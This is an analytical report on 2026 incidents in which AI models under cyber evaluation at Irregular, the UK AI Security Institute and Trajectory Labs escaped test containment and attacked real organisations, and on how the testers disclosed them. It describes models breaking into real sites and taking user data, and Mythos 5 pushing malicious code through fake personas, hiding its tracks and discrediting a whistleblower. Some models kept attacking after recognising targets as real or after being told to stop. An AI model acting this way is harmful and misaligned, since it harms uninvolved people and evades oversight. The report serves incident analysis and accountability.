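A testing firm has some good reasons to let customers speak first. The customer may hold the transcripts and be able to give a fuller account, as Anthropic did. Details of an unreleased model are the developer's secrets. Affected organisations need time to repair their systems, because a report that identifies a poorly protected company invites other attackers. For the same reason, security researchers commonly hold back news of a flaw until its owner has fixed it. If a firm publicised its customers' failures without their agreement, those customers might also be less willing to share records after the next failure.

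These reasons justify a delay of days or perhaps a few weeks. Irregular says it had fixed the fault before Anthropic's report of 30 July, so its silence after that date did not protect a network that was still open. The firm could have described the fault without identifying a victim or an unreleased model. Anthropic and OpenAI showed that a developer could prepare a public statement in six days.

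The delay deprived people outside these companies of an early warning. Other testing firms could have used one to check their own networks for the same mistake. Organisations that a model had attacked without anyone noticing could have searched their logs, which many companies delete after a few weeks or months. Anthropic's report gave a partial warning by urging other developers to review their tests, but it described only Anthropic's incidents, so outsiders could not tell from it how many customers had the same problem.

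The staggered announcements also made the events harder to interpret. Constantin points out that four developers each losing control of a model would be evidence of what models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem. For weeks, the public had reason to believe that four developers had separately lost control. Constantin's distinction is a little too simple, because Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that a system was real. Even so, policymakers deciding whether to regulate models or testing firms needed to know early that the four cases had a common source.

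Giving the number of affected customers without their names would have offered little anonymity. Once three of Irregular's four known large developer customers had come forward, a statement that there was one more would have pointed to Google. It would have been better for Irregular and its customers to agree on a single date for all the announcements, ideally in contracts signed before anything went wrong, because otherwise the public doesn't get the full picture until the slowest customer discloses.

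The firm was therefore reasonable to wait until the first week of August. It is harder to defend its refusal on 7 August to say whether there were more cases, though contracts that are not public may have left it little choice. Confidentiality did not require it to write on 14 August that all the relevant customers had commented.

### What the episode cost Irregular

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, including those that did not involve Irregular, and Irregular paused the evaluations involved in OpenAI's case. Neither company has said publicly when the evaluations resumed, so nobody outside the companies can estimate the lost income. According to EconoTimes, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the firm had corrected the fault the same day. He presumably meant the day the firm learned of it, since the connection had been open for months. If the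 repair took only a day, it cost the firm little. The extra manual review and the new internal team that Irregular has promised would cost more, but it has published no budget for them.

Omer Nevo told Globes that the firm had lost no customers. None is known to have left, and customers' public statements are consistent with his claim. Anthropic wrote on 30 July that it looked forward to more joint work with Irregular, and OpenAI wrote on 4 August that it would continue the partnership. Google said in September that it had worked with the firm on changes to its testing. These statements are better evidence than the firm's own, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's came within days of the discovery, before either company could have completed a serious review of Irregular. The statements may also be mere courtesy, and a customer can stay on while ordering less.

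Nevo said in September, before Google's confirmation, that the firm's volume of work with the major developers had grown over the past year. This is limited evidence of growth, because most of that year came before the incidents were public. His statement would be true even if orders had grown until July and then stalled.

The incidents may have brought Irregular business. Nevo said that clients wanted the firm to lead joint research on how such tests should run, and that more people were applying for jobs there. OpenAI plans to contribute to the firm's white paper on safe containment. Irregular may therefore help to write the standards by which customers judge it and its rivals, though its first-hand knowledge of how containment fails gives customers a sound reason to involve it. Gilead notes that the announcements also publicized the young company's enviable list of customers.

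The incidents do not seem to have deterred investors. On 23 September, five days after Google's confirmation, Globes reported that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading the new funding round at a valuation of $1.5 billion. That is about 3.3 times the valuation of a year earlier. The terms could still change, Irregular did not comment, and there is no public confirmation that the round closed. Even if it did, the incidents may have harmed the firm, because investors might have offered more without them. For example, if similar firms had become five times as valuable over that year (an invented figure), Irregular would be worth a third less than if it had kept pace.

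There is no public evidence that anyone has sued Irregular or that a regulator or police force has opened an inquiry into it. This is only weak evidence that the firm has escaped legal trouble. Irregular and its customers did not answer Martin's question about contact with the police. In August, The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators. The victims remain unnamed and could settle any claims privately. By October, Dempsey wrote in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that there were so many lawsuits and investigations over AI that it was hard to keep track of them. His account starts with OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, however, and does not show that anyone is pursuing Irregular.

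### Whether reputation punished the firm

The Irregular case suggests that damage to reputation is not a reliable penalty for unsafe testing. The failure was serious, the firm's largest customers all knew about it, and newspapers covered it for weeks, but the only visible penalties were a pause of unknown length and some bad publicity. There is no public evidence that the firm lost a contract, lowered its prices or received a worse offer from investors.

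In the hypothetical example of a containment check, concern for its reputation gave the firm a financial reason to prevent break-ins only if customers learned of one and then took enough business away. Irregular's customers did eventually learn of the incidents, so the second condition is probably the weak point. If customers keep buying anyway, the firm loses almost no profit, and better detection of break-ins would not give it a financial reason to prevent them.

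The customers had reasons to keep Irregular that had little to do with its conduct. Some had made mistakes of their own in the same tests, and dismissing Irregular would have drawn attention to those mistakes. Replacing its library of scenarios just before a model release would also have been difficult. And a supplier that has just had a damaging incident may be more careful than a rival that has never looked for leaks.

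Anthropic also said it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", a practice from software engineering in which people examine a failure without punishing those involved, so that others will report theirs. This probably helps failures come to light, but it also removes much of the reputational penalty that is supposed to keep firms careful. An industry that wants both open reporting and careful testing may therefore need to penalize the break-in itself, for example by requiring the firm to compensate the victims, and to treat firms more leniently if they report a break-in promptly.

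Outsiders can't see whether customers have imposed stricter contracts or placed smaller orders, but they can read developers' system cards, which often name outside evaluators. If the cards name Irregular less often after July 2026, compared with other testing firms, that would suggest it has lost work. Rival firms can see only the public outcome, which gives them little reason to think they would lose their customers over a similar leak.

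## Irregular's published account and what reviewers said of it

Irregular published its post-mortem, an account of the failure, its causes and the remedies, on Friday 14 August 2026. Until then it had commented on the break-ins only briefly, through a spokesperson. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* summarised the post neutrally and noted that it was unsigned. The Record asked security experts about the post, and all those it quoted were critical.

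### What Irregular wrote

Irregular blamed the unintended internet connection and the fictional company's name, which matched a real domain. It stressed that it had never told any model to attack that domain.

The firm said it missed the break-ins because they were rare, occurring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and because monitoring software also flags permitted attacks. It also said its usual turnaround was 48 to 72 hours.

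Irregular also defended internet access in tests by saying it makes them more realistic. This is a good reason to allow access in some tests, but it doesn't excuse a connection that nobody meant to leave open. A tester that allows access on purpose can tell the model which systems are off limits and monitor its outgoing connections.

After the discovery, Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed the relevant logs. It promised much more manual review of what models do during tests, several layers of detection, and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's setup with the customer, recheck fictional names before each run, agree in advance how to share evidence such as transcripts, and publish a white paper on best practices. CyberScoop observed that the firm gave few details of how it had fixed the original fault.

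### One cause and several incidents

Irregular wrote that every public disclosure after Anthropic's concerned the same underlying issue, so these were "not materially separate incidents". A week earlier, its spokesperson had told Martin that the cases involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared root cause does not turn several events into a single incident. He is right. If a locksmith fits the same faulty lock to five houses and a burglar enters all five, the locksmith made one mistake, but there were five burglaries. The developers' own disclosures give very different totals depending on what one counts:

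| What is counted | Known on 14 August | Known after Google's confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying issues, according to Irregular | 1 | 1 |
| Developers whose models broke in | 3 | 4 |
| Runs with a break-in | At least 8 | At least 11 |
| Organisations broken into | 3 to 5 | 5 to 8 |

The lower figures for organisations apply if the company with the matching name was the same in every developer's tests. The table leaves out the January incident that Anthropic found later.

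Counting causes helps people decide what to repair. Constantin adopted Irregular's view when she concluded that the breaches were substantially one problem at one supplier. But an outsider assessing the harm from the tests needs the number of organisations, and someone estimating the risk of the next test needs the number of runs. Irregular published neither figure, instead using phrases such as "a handful of cases" and "a limited number of times".

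Woodward also saw a contradiction in the post, because Irregular described its customers' cases as one issue but also connected internet access with "many different recent incidents by multiple organizations". "Both cannot be true," he said. This objection is weaker. The second statement was about the whole industry, and other organisations had had their own incidents, including the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI with its break-in at Hugging Face, so both statements could be true.

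Anthropic's incidents offered separate lessons, because the models reached the internet by different routes, and closing one would have left the others open. If "materially" means that the separate cases offered no separate lessons, it is wrong for these incidents.

### The "single evaluation scenario"

The post's opening summary traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario". Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and only one of them depended on the matching name.

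Irregular's wording can be read so that the two companies agree. It wrote that all "subsequent" disclosures, meaning those after 30 July, referred to an issue Anthropic had disclosed first. As of 14 August, those disclosures were OpenAI's and Meta's. OpenAI described the same kind of name match, and Meta called its case similar to earlier ones. If "the issue" means the matching name, it may well have come from one scenario.

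Even on this reading, the post leaves out most of what went wrong. Irregular said it would "mainly focus" on the incident with the matching name and never discussed Anthropic's other two. A customer or policymaker who read only the summary would have concluded that one scenario needed repair, although Anthropic's already public report showed that models had reached the internet from at least three.

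The claim is even harder to support in Google's case. Milwaukee Sun's *Gemini accessed three companies in first known Google AI breakout* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying in September that it involved the same issue as the other developers' cases. But according to TechSpot, only one of the three companies shared its name with the fictional target. The three cases have the same cause only if "the issue" now means the open internet connection, which was not confined to one scenario.

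Loose terminology may explain part of the problem. Later in the post, Irregular says the issues arose in one of its most sophisticated "evaluation sets", and a set could contain several scenarios. OpenAI, passing on what Irregular had told it, referred to related incidents "from the same testing environment". An outsider can't tell whether the "evaluation set" and the "testing environment" are the same thing. A list of the affected scenarios, identified by number if their contents were secret, would have made this clear.

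The two accounts also differ on a smaller point, the stolen credentials. Citing Irregular's investigation, OpenAI said that its model had used credentials to operate the same site it had broken into. Irregular mentioned a model that picked up credentials on a different site with a similar name. These are probably two separate cases, but Irregular did not link any event in its post to a particular customer or model.

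This vagueness contributed to errors in press coverage. CyberScoop attributed the attacks on the matching domain to Mythos, although Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.7 carried them out. It also listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, which OpenAI had named only in connection with the UK institute's tests. A reporter who had to combine a vague post with several other companies' statements could easily make such mistakes.

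### Which customers Irregular waited for, and who found the fault

Irregular's claim to have waited for "all relevant customers" was misleading, because Google had not yet commented. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt the hacks did not require public disclosure.

This suggests how Irregular could have believed what it wrote. If Google had told the firm that it had no plans to comment, Irregular may not have counted Google among the relevant customers. The claim would then be true but nearly uninformative, because it would mean only that Irregular waited for every customer that planned to comment.

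The post is also unclear about who discovered the break-ins. Irregular wrote that it had identified them "as part of our review", and later that it had acted "after working with one of our customers on the issue". But Anthropic had found the first cases and alerted Irregular. The firm's wording is not strictly false, since it did conduct a review and may have found the other developers' cases itself. Even so, it should have said plainly that it had failed to detect the first cases, because that is one of the most important facts about its monitoring.

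Irregular's assurance that there were "no active issues" has a similar weakness, because the firm said in the same post that its audit was still under way. An unfinished audit can support only a statement about the faults found so far. The spokesperson quoted by the Milwaukee Sun in September was more careful, saying the firm had resolved "all known issues".

### Three explanations for the matching name

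Irregular gave three explanations for how a fictional company came to share its name with a real domain. It blamed "human oversight". It said the initial check had missed the connection because the domain was not widely known. In its list of lessons, it also pointed out that someone can register a matching domain after a scenario is finished.

Woodward told The Record that these explanations imply, respectively, a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and a matter of timing. He said only one could be the actual cause and that Irregular had not said which. The first two are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a person can carelessly overlook an obscure website. The third does conflict with them, because nobody can overlook a domain that does not exist yet.

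Irregular wrote that the initial review had failed to identify the connection, which makes sense only if the domain already existed. This suggests an oversight, and the site's obscurity is a poor excuse because anyone can check in seconds whether a domain is registered, however little traffic the site gets. The firm may have relied on a web search for the name, which might miss a little-known company, instead of looking up the domain.

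The cause determines which remedy would work. Irregular promised to recheck names continuously, and Woodward noted that this directly addresses only domains that appear later. If the original check was inadequate, repeating it would produce the same wrong answer. A better method would be to look up the name under all common domain endings, then register the free ones so that nobody else can take them. Irregular could have clarified the cause, without identifying the company, by giving the years when it designed the scenario and when someone registered the domain.

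### The sentence about customers' data

Irregular wrote that it had no evidence of "a customer's systems being breached or customer's data being leaked". Its customers are AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, not the companies that the models broke into, so the statement doesn't cover those companies.

Woodward called the sentence "probably true as intended" but thought its position in the post could mislead readers. They might take "customer's data" to mean the data of ordinary people who use the affected companies' services. Claude Opus 4.7 did download such data in one run at the company with the matching name, taking all users' email addresses.

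The sentence has a legitimate purpose, because a developer would want to know that its unreleased model and test results were safe. Irregular also disclosed the intrusion later in the same post, listing the extraction of credentials and access to a production database among the models' actions. The firm could have avoided the misleading impression by writing "AI developer" instead of "customer" and stating in the next sentence what the affected companies had lost.

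### Whether the incident revealed anything about the models

Irregular concluded that the incident showed nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site was easy to exploit. That supports the conclusion about capabilities, since the break-in required no unusual skill, but not the one about behaviour. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and continued to attack it, which the site's weakness doesn't explain.

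Anthropic's later work also makes the claim about behaviour hard to accept. In September, Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated version of the scenario in which Mythos 5 had published its package. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning. They took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true here, so the result may not carry over to real systems. Still, the models differed under similar conditions, so behaviour matters as well as the network.

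Irregular has an interest in this question, because its customers have less to explain if the models behaved unremarkably. But the claim is not entirely self-serving, since it leaves the firm's own containment as the main cause.

It also raises the question of how well the firm had prepared, since few organisations are better placed to predict what a capable model will do with an open connection. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a significant rise in models' ability to attack computers. Newer models can solve some of the firm's private tasks that earlier ones could not, such as chaining several vulnerabilities into a working attack.

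### What a rate of 1 in 10,000 means

Even at a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000, the risk of a break-in adds up because Irregular runs thousands of simulations for a single test. If each run independently has a probability *p* of leading to a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 10,000, that chance is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

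| Number of runs | Expected break-ins | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99% |

Irregular said "fewer than", so the true rate may be lower. Anthropic found a rate of about 1 in 23,500 in its own review, which still gives about a 35% chance of a break-in in 10,000 runs. A firm that does 20 tests a year with 3,000 runs each (invented figures) would need a rate of about 1 in 1.2 million to keep its yearly chance of a break-in below 5%. That is over a hundred times lower than the figure Irregular published.

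Runs are not independent, because many share the same fault. Four of Anthropic's six break-ins came from one scenario. With this kind of clustering, a period with no break-ins is more likely than the table suggests, but when break-ins do happen, several tend to happen together. If break-ins always came in groups of four, at the same average rate, the chance of any during 10,000 runs would fall to about 22%.

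An average can also hide a very dangerous scenario. If the scenario with the matching name had made up 1% of all runs (another invented figure) and caused all the break-ins, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean that 1 in 100 of its runs attacked a real company. Including many harmless runs in the total would lower the overall rate without making any test safer. Irregular did not publish rates by scenario or define an "advanced" simulation.

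The published rate covers only detected break-ins. Irregular emphasised how hard they are to detect, which is a reason to suspect that the true number is higher. Anthropic's first search missed a case even though the company knew what to look for.

The firm also counted each run that went astray as an incident when it calculated a rate, though elsewhere in the post it argued that the cases were not separate. If the rate covers every break-in that the four developers disclosed, of which there were at least 11, the firm must have run more than 110,000 advanced simulations. That is plausible for a firm with four large customers, but Irregular never gave the total, so outsiders cannot check it.

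The share of runs that go wrong matters little to the people affected. In a single run, Claude Mythos 5 got its harmful package onto 15 real systems.

### Manual review as both insufficient and a safeguard

The low rate does support Irregular's point that people can't catch such incidents just by reading transcripts. At 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 1% chance of finding a break-in. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000, each possibly hundreds of turns long.

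Irregular nevertheless made more manual review one of its main remedies, which The Record called potentially contradictory. The two positions are compatible because the firm described manual review as insufficient "though still necessary". Software can select suspicious runs for people to judge. But Irregular did not explain how it would choose the runs, and without good selection people would find little by reading more of them.

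Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, found Irregular's account confusing because reviewing what models do is "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". He thought the firm should have solved the problem before offering testing services. Irregular could reply that its customers pay it to measure what a model can do, which requires little more than checking whether the model found the flag. That would explain the gap in its review, but a firm that lets models carry out attacks also has to know which systems they are attacking.

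Irregular's explanation for missing the break-ins fits an open network much better than the closed one it says it intended. The firm compared its monitoring task to finding a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack", which is a fair description when a model has permission to use the internet. But Irregular also said that the access was unintentional, and on a network that was supposed to be closed, a simple alarm on outgoing connections would have been enough.

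### The case for the post

Zack Korman, chief executive of the AI security company Embroidery, called the post "such an embarrassing post-mortem" and "full of excuses". Woodward found "a lot of marketing spin" in it, with some justification. Irregular wrote, for instance, that the problems its evaluations had uncovered showed the need for rigorous testing, and so used a failure of its own product to promote that product.

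The critics nevertheless gave the firm too little credit. Irregular admitted a human error and conceded that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind. A company that wanted only to protect itself would have blamed the unpredictability of advanced models. The Record wrote that the post contained no new information, but the turnaround time, the rate, the second website and the description of the scenario all went beyond what the developers had published. The Record also wrote that Irregular had not stated whether affected third parties had received notice, but Irregular said twice that it had taken steps to notify them. It gave no dates and did not say whether it had reached them all.

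The firm also had good reasons to leave some things out. The need to protect its customers' secrets and the safety and privacy of the affected companies justified withholding details as much as it had justified letting customers speak first. The audit was unfinished, and an early figure that later proved wrong would have damaged trust more than giving no figure. The post's full title includes the words "Ongoing Findings", and the firm promised to share further results where relevant.

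Irregular may also have feared lawsuits, since the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. A lawyer would probably have advised it to admit as little as possible. Silence for that reason is understandable, but it protects the firm rather than its customers or victims.

These reasons justify leaving out names, transcripts and technical details about the victims, but not the phrase "all relevant customers" or the claim about a single scenario. They also do not explain why Irregular gave no deadline for any of its remedies. The firm could have marked its numbers as provisional, as companies often do when reporting on an ongoing investigation. It could also have given the total number of break-ins across all customers without revealing how many each one had.

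### What would have made the post checkable

"Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," Woodward told The Record. He pointed out that Irregular gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the corrective measures, and set no criteria that others could use to verify them.

His verdict is slightly too strong. Outsiders could check the claim about a single scenario against Anthropic's report and, from September, the claim about relevant customers against Google's confirmation, but only because other companies had published the necessary facts. Nobody outside Irregular can check its more important claims, which are that it has fixed the fault, that it has no other open connections and that break-ins are as rare as it says.

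Anthropic's report of 30 July is a useful comparison because it concerns some of the same tests and a company with similar reasons for secrecy:

| What readers need | Irregular, 14 August | Anthropic, 30 July |
|---|---|---|
| Number of break-ins | A "handful" of cases | 6 runs at three organisations |
| Number of runs examined | Not given | 141,006 |
| Models involved | Not named | Two named, one described as an internal research model |
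| Dates | Repair finished before 30 July, no dates for the break-ins | Earliest month, and exact days for the search and the notices |
| Evidence | None published | One redacted transcript promised within a week |
| Outside review | None announced | In discussion with METR |

Anthropic published all this without naming any affected company. Its report had gaps too, including no deadlines for its changes to testing. But its precise statements can be checked against later evidence. A seventh run from the same period would disprove Anthropic's count of six, but not necessarily "a handful".

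Remedies need to be described with the same precision. "Significantly expanding" manual review could mean reading ten more transcripts or ten thousand. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had published a more detailed report on its own incident, named three changes it would make before resuming its riskiest tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on each change. The institute was still judging its own work, but readers could compare what it had promised with what it said it had done.

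An outside examiner could go further and test specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside AI developers should try to verify or falsify such claims and publish the results. Apollo, which tests models for covert disobedience, wrote this about developers, but the method would suit testing firms too. Irregular could claim, for example, that it tries every route to the internet before each closed test and stops the run if any connection gets through. An examiner with access to the firm's systems could then open a connection without warning and see how long the firm takes to notice.

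## The UK AI Security Institute, a public tester with a similar incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests many of the same models as Irregular but sells nothing to the companies that make them. In late July 2026, while Anthropic was tracing the break-ins from Irregular's environments, models in one of AISI's own tests acted against real people. Comparing the two cases helps separate the effects of selling to AI companies from the hazards of testing itself.

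### A test with the internet left on

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network, with an existing one. Seven models attempted hacking challenges on the two ranges, in 122 runs altogether. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Virtual machines separated the models from AISI's other systems, and no model tried to break out.

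AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters. It did not tell the models to leave real systems and people alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models that their developers had trained to behave well.

AISI knew about the open connection and could have planned for it, but it did not watch the runs live. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, which makes their absence here harder to excuse.

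In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. Some of the break-ins from Irregular's environments had also followed dead ends. But dead ends don't fully explain the AISI incident, because the model sometimes misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed.

### What the models did

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run, and the other five models took none.

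In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people rely on. It proposed a malicious change to an open-source project on GitHub and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding assistants to run malicious code.

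One model left public messages offering to work with other models on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later models found and used the accounts. The runs were not independent, so the figure of one in five may overstate how often Mythos 5 would start behaving this way unaided.

The maintainer refused the code. SC Media identifies the project as myNetwork and reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old outsider, had warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The model then used a fake account to try to discredit him.

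AISI's security team received an alert on the morning of 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, an anonymity network the model was using to get around GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The response was quick, but the alert came three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. The model was still running when it reacted to the public challenge, so outsiders probably noticed the attack before the institute did.

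AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but this defines "harm" narrowly, because the model had lied to a maintainer and attacked the credibility of the person who raised the alarm. The outcome was still milder than in the Irregular cases, where models reached production databases.

### Unsafe testing without a customer

The case shows that a tester can run unsafe tests without a commercial motive. No customer had ordered this exercise, and a product launch probably did not depend on it, since its purpose was to compare two ranges. AISI also had warnings. Four days before the first unsanctioned actions, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and AISI published its own finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

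AISI had nothing to sell, so habit and a desire for realism seem to have been enough to explain its test settings. It wanted to know what the models could really do, and it describes the settings as common practice in the field. Irregular, which can charge for realism, defends internet access on the same grounds.

Public ownership also does not make a tester bear the losses it causes to outsiders. A government institute has no profit to protect, but its staff and budget are limited. At AISI, an outsider again had to deal with the attack.

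None of this shows that commercial pressure is harmless, and the two testers' incident rates can't settle the question because they aren't comparable. AISI's rate was about 1 run in 12, and Irregular's was fewer than 1 in 10,000. But AISI counted failed attempts, reviewed every run and had opened the connection in all of them, and about a third of its runs used the model that behaved worst. Irregular's figure covers a wider mix of tests and counts only detected cases. AISI's older tests would give a fairer baseline, and in August the institute said it was auditing them for similar behaviour.

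### How the two reports compare

AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. Irregular's post-mortem came 18 days after Anthropic had notified the firm.

| | AISI, 4 August | Irregular, 14 August |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two named, with the number of runs for each | None named |
| Counts | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | A "handful" of cases |
| Dates of the incident | 25 to 28 July, with the time from alert to shutdown | None |
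| Notification | GitHub notified before publication, its affected users and other parties also contacted | Steps taken, without dates |
| Outside review | Planned with METR, scope not settled | None announced |

AISI also released a technical report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long and lists five factors that may have contributed to the models' behaviour. Several of these factors were AISI's own decisions.

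AISI's account still resembles Irregular's in some ways. AISI wrote that its 19 cases "were not separate incidents", and Irregular drew criticism for a similar claim. But AISI printed the number next to the claim, so readers can reject the interpretation and still use the figure. AISI also used its failure to argue for its own work. It called the models' conduct "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and said that it had surfaced in a "controlled evaluation", when the main problem was that nobody was controlling what the models did online. AISI has nothing to sell, so an organisation evidently doesn't need a commercial motive to write this way.

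### Other explanations for the fuller report

AISI may have reported more because it had no customers to protect. But it is also part of a government department, so it answers to ministers and Parliament, and journalists can send it freedom of information requests. A single case can't separate the effect of this accountability from the effect of having no customers. Accountability gives an institute a reason not to stay silent, but public bodies can still issue short, uninformative statements.

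A more mundane explanation is that AISI could not have kept the incident quiet. The attack took place on a public website, and any of the people there who had recognised the code as malicious could have told the story first. The first known victims of the Irregular break-ins, by contrast, had noticed nothing. An organisation that expects others to expose it does better to publish early and in full. Openness was also easier because the worst attempts failed, so AISI did not have to describe stolen data to people who might bring claims.

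Better detection explains part of the difference. AISI caught the behaviour itself and had only 122 runs to review, whereas Irregular had to search months of tests for several customers. That may be why Irregular had no final count by 14 August, but it doesn't explain why the firm hadn't given model names and dates, which Anthropic had already published for some of the same tests.

Anthropic's report is also the best evidence against a simple link between profit and secrecy. It was roughly as detailed as AISI's, although Anthropic is a company with a great deal to lose. Anthropic and AISI were each describing tests they had run themselves, whereas Irregular was writing about its customers' products and probably needed their permission. That need seems to explain Irregular's vagueness better than the profit motive in general, although Google and Meta published little even though they were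 free to describe their own models. If the need for permission is the reason, a commercial tester with contracts that let it publish could report as fully as a public one.

### What later investigations added

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident, although no customer had demanded it. It then tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing. The pause lasted about two months for at least some tests.

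The institute also studied why the model had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with simulated tools. In long tasks, software replaces a model's history with a summary so the model can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code change and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued to attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

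They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60% of samples, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or less. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

A tester that has to explain its own failure has a reason to emphasise the model's faults, but Irregular had the opposite interest. Järviniemi and colleagues do say that testers must secure their environments however well a model behaves. Anthropic's separate analysis also supports their finding, even though Anthropic's interest was opposite to AISI's and it could have blamed the test design. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called its own model's behaviour severe.

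The two organisations agree less about why Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out test awareness. The newer models often considered that they might be in a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 rarely did.

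AISI let a small group of Anthropic's researchers read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group read redacted ones. It has also been sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which METR had not published by early December 2026. Until METR publishes it, the count of 19 actions depends mainly on AISI's own reading of the transcripts, though Anthropic could dispute it.

### Dependence without payment

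AISI is less independent than its funding suggests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days. eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. The White House's request, rather than the July incident, may explain this. But because developers can refuse it access at will, AISI has some of the same reasons as a paid tester to avoid offending them.

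AISI has still published unwelcome results. On 28 September, around the time of the interruption, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is some evidence of independence, although an institute that has already lost early access risks less by displeasing a developer.

The two cases are also connected, because AISI and Irregular have worked together on a study of how much computing power a model needs during testing to show what it can do. Testers who share methods may also share assumptions, including the assumption that a capable model with internet access would use it only to download tools.

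## Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, an incident reported by both sides

In October 2026, AI agents being tested at Trajectory Labs tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Trajectory is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Trajectory and Epoch both published reports on the incident on the same day in November. In the Irregular cases, by contrast, the public heard from the tester and its customers but not from the companies that the models had broken into.

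Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, and states that the agents accessed no private data. Neely's *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026) summarises both reports and argues that such documents already do some of a regulator's work.

### An impossible task and an order never to give up

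Trajectory was running an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it a reason to misbehave. According to Neely, the agents had an impossible task and instructions never to stop or give up. They searched Epoch's website for benchmark answers that did not exist.

The agents searched for hidden endpoints, which are web addresses that a site uses but doesn't link to. They also tried an SQL injection, which means sending text that a site's database will run as a command. They posed as Epoch employees, using real names and job titles.

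The dead ends in the Irregular and AISI tests were set-up faults, but Trajectory's task seems to have been impossible on purpose, since an alignment evaluation often needs to put a model under pressure. The order never to give up also removed the option of quitting, which had worked well in Anthropic's replays.

The instructions explain why the agents kept going but don't excuse their methods, since an agent can keep working on a problem indefinitely without attacking anybody's database. Still, the result shows what these agents may do when forbidden to quit, which is probably worse than what they do in ordinary use.

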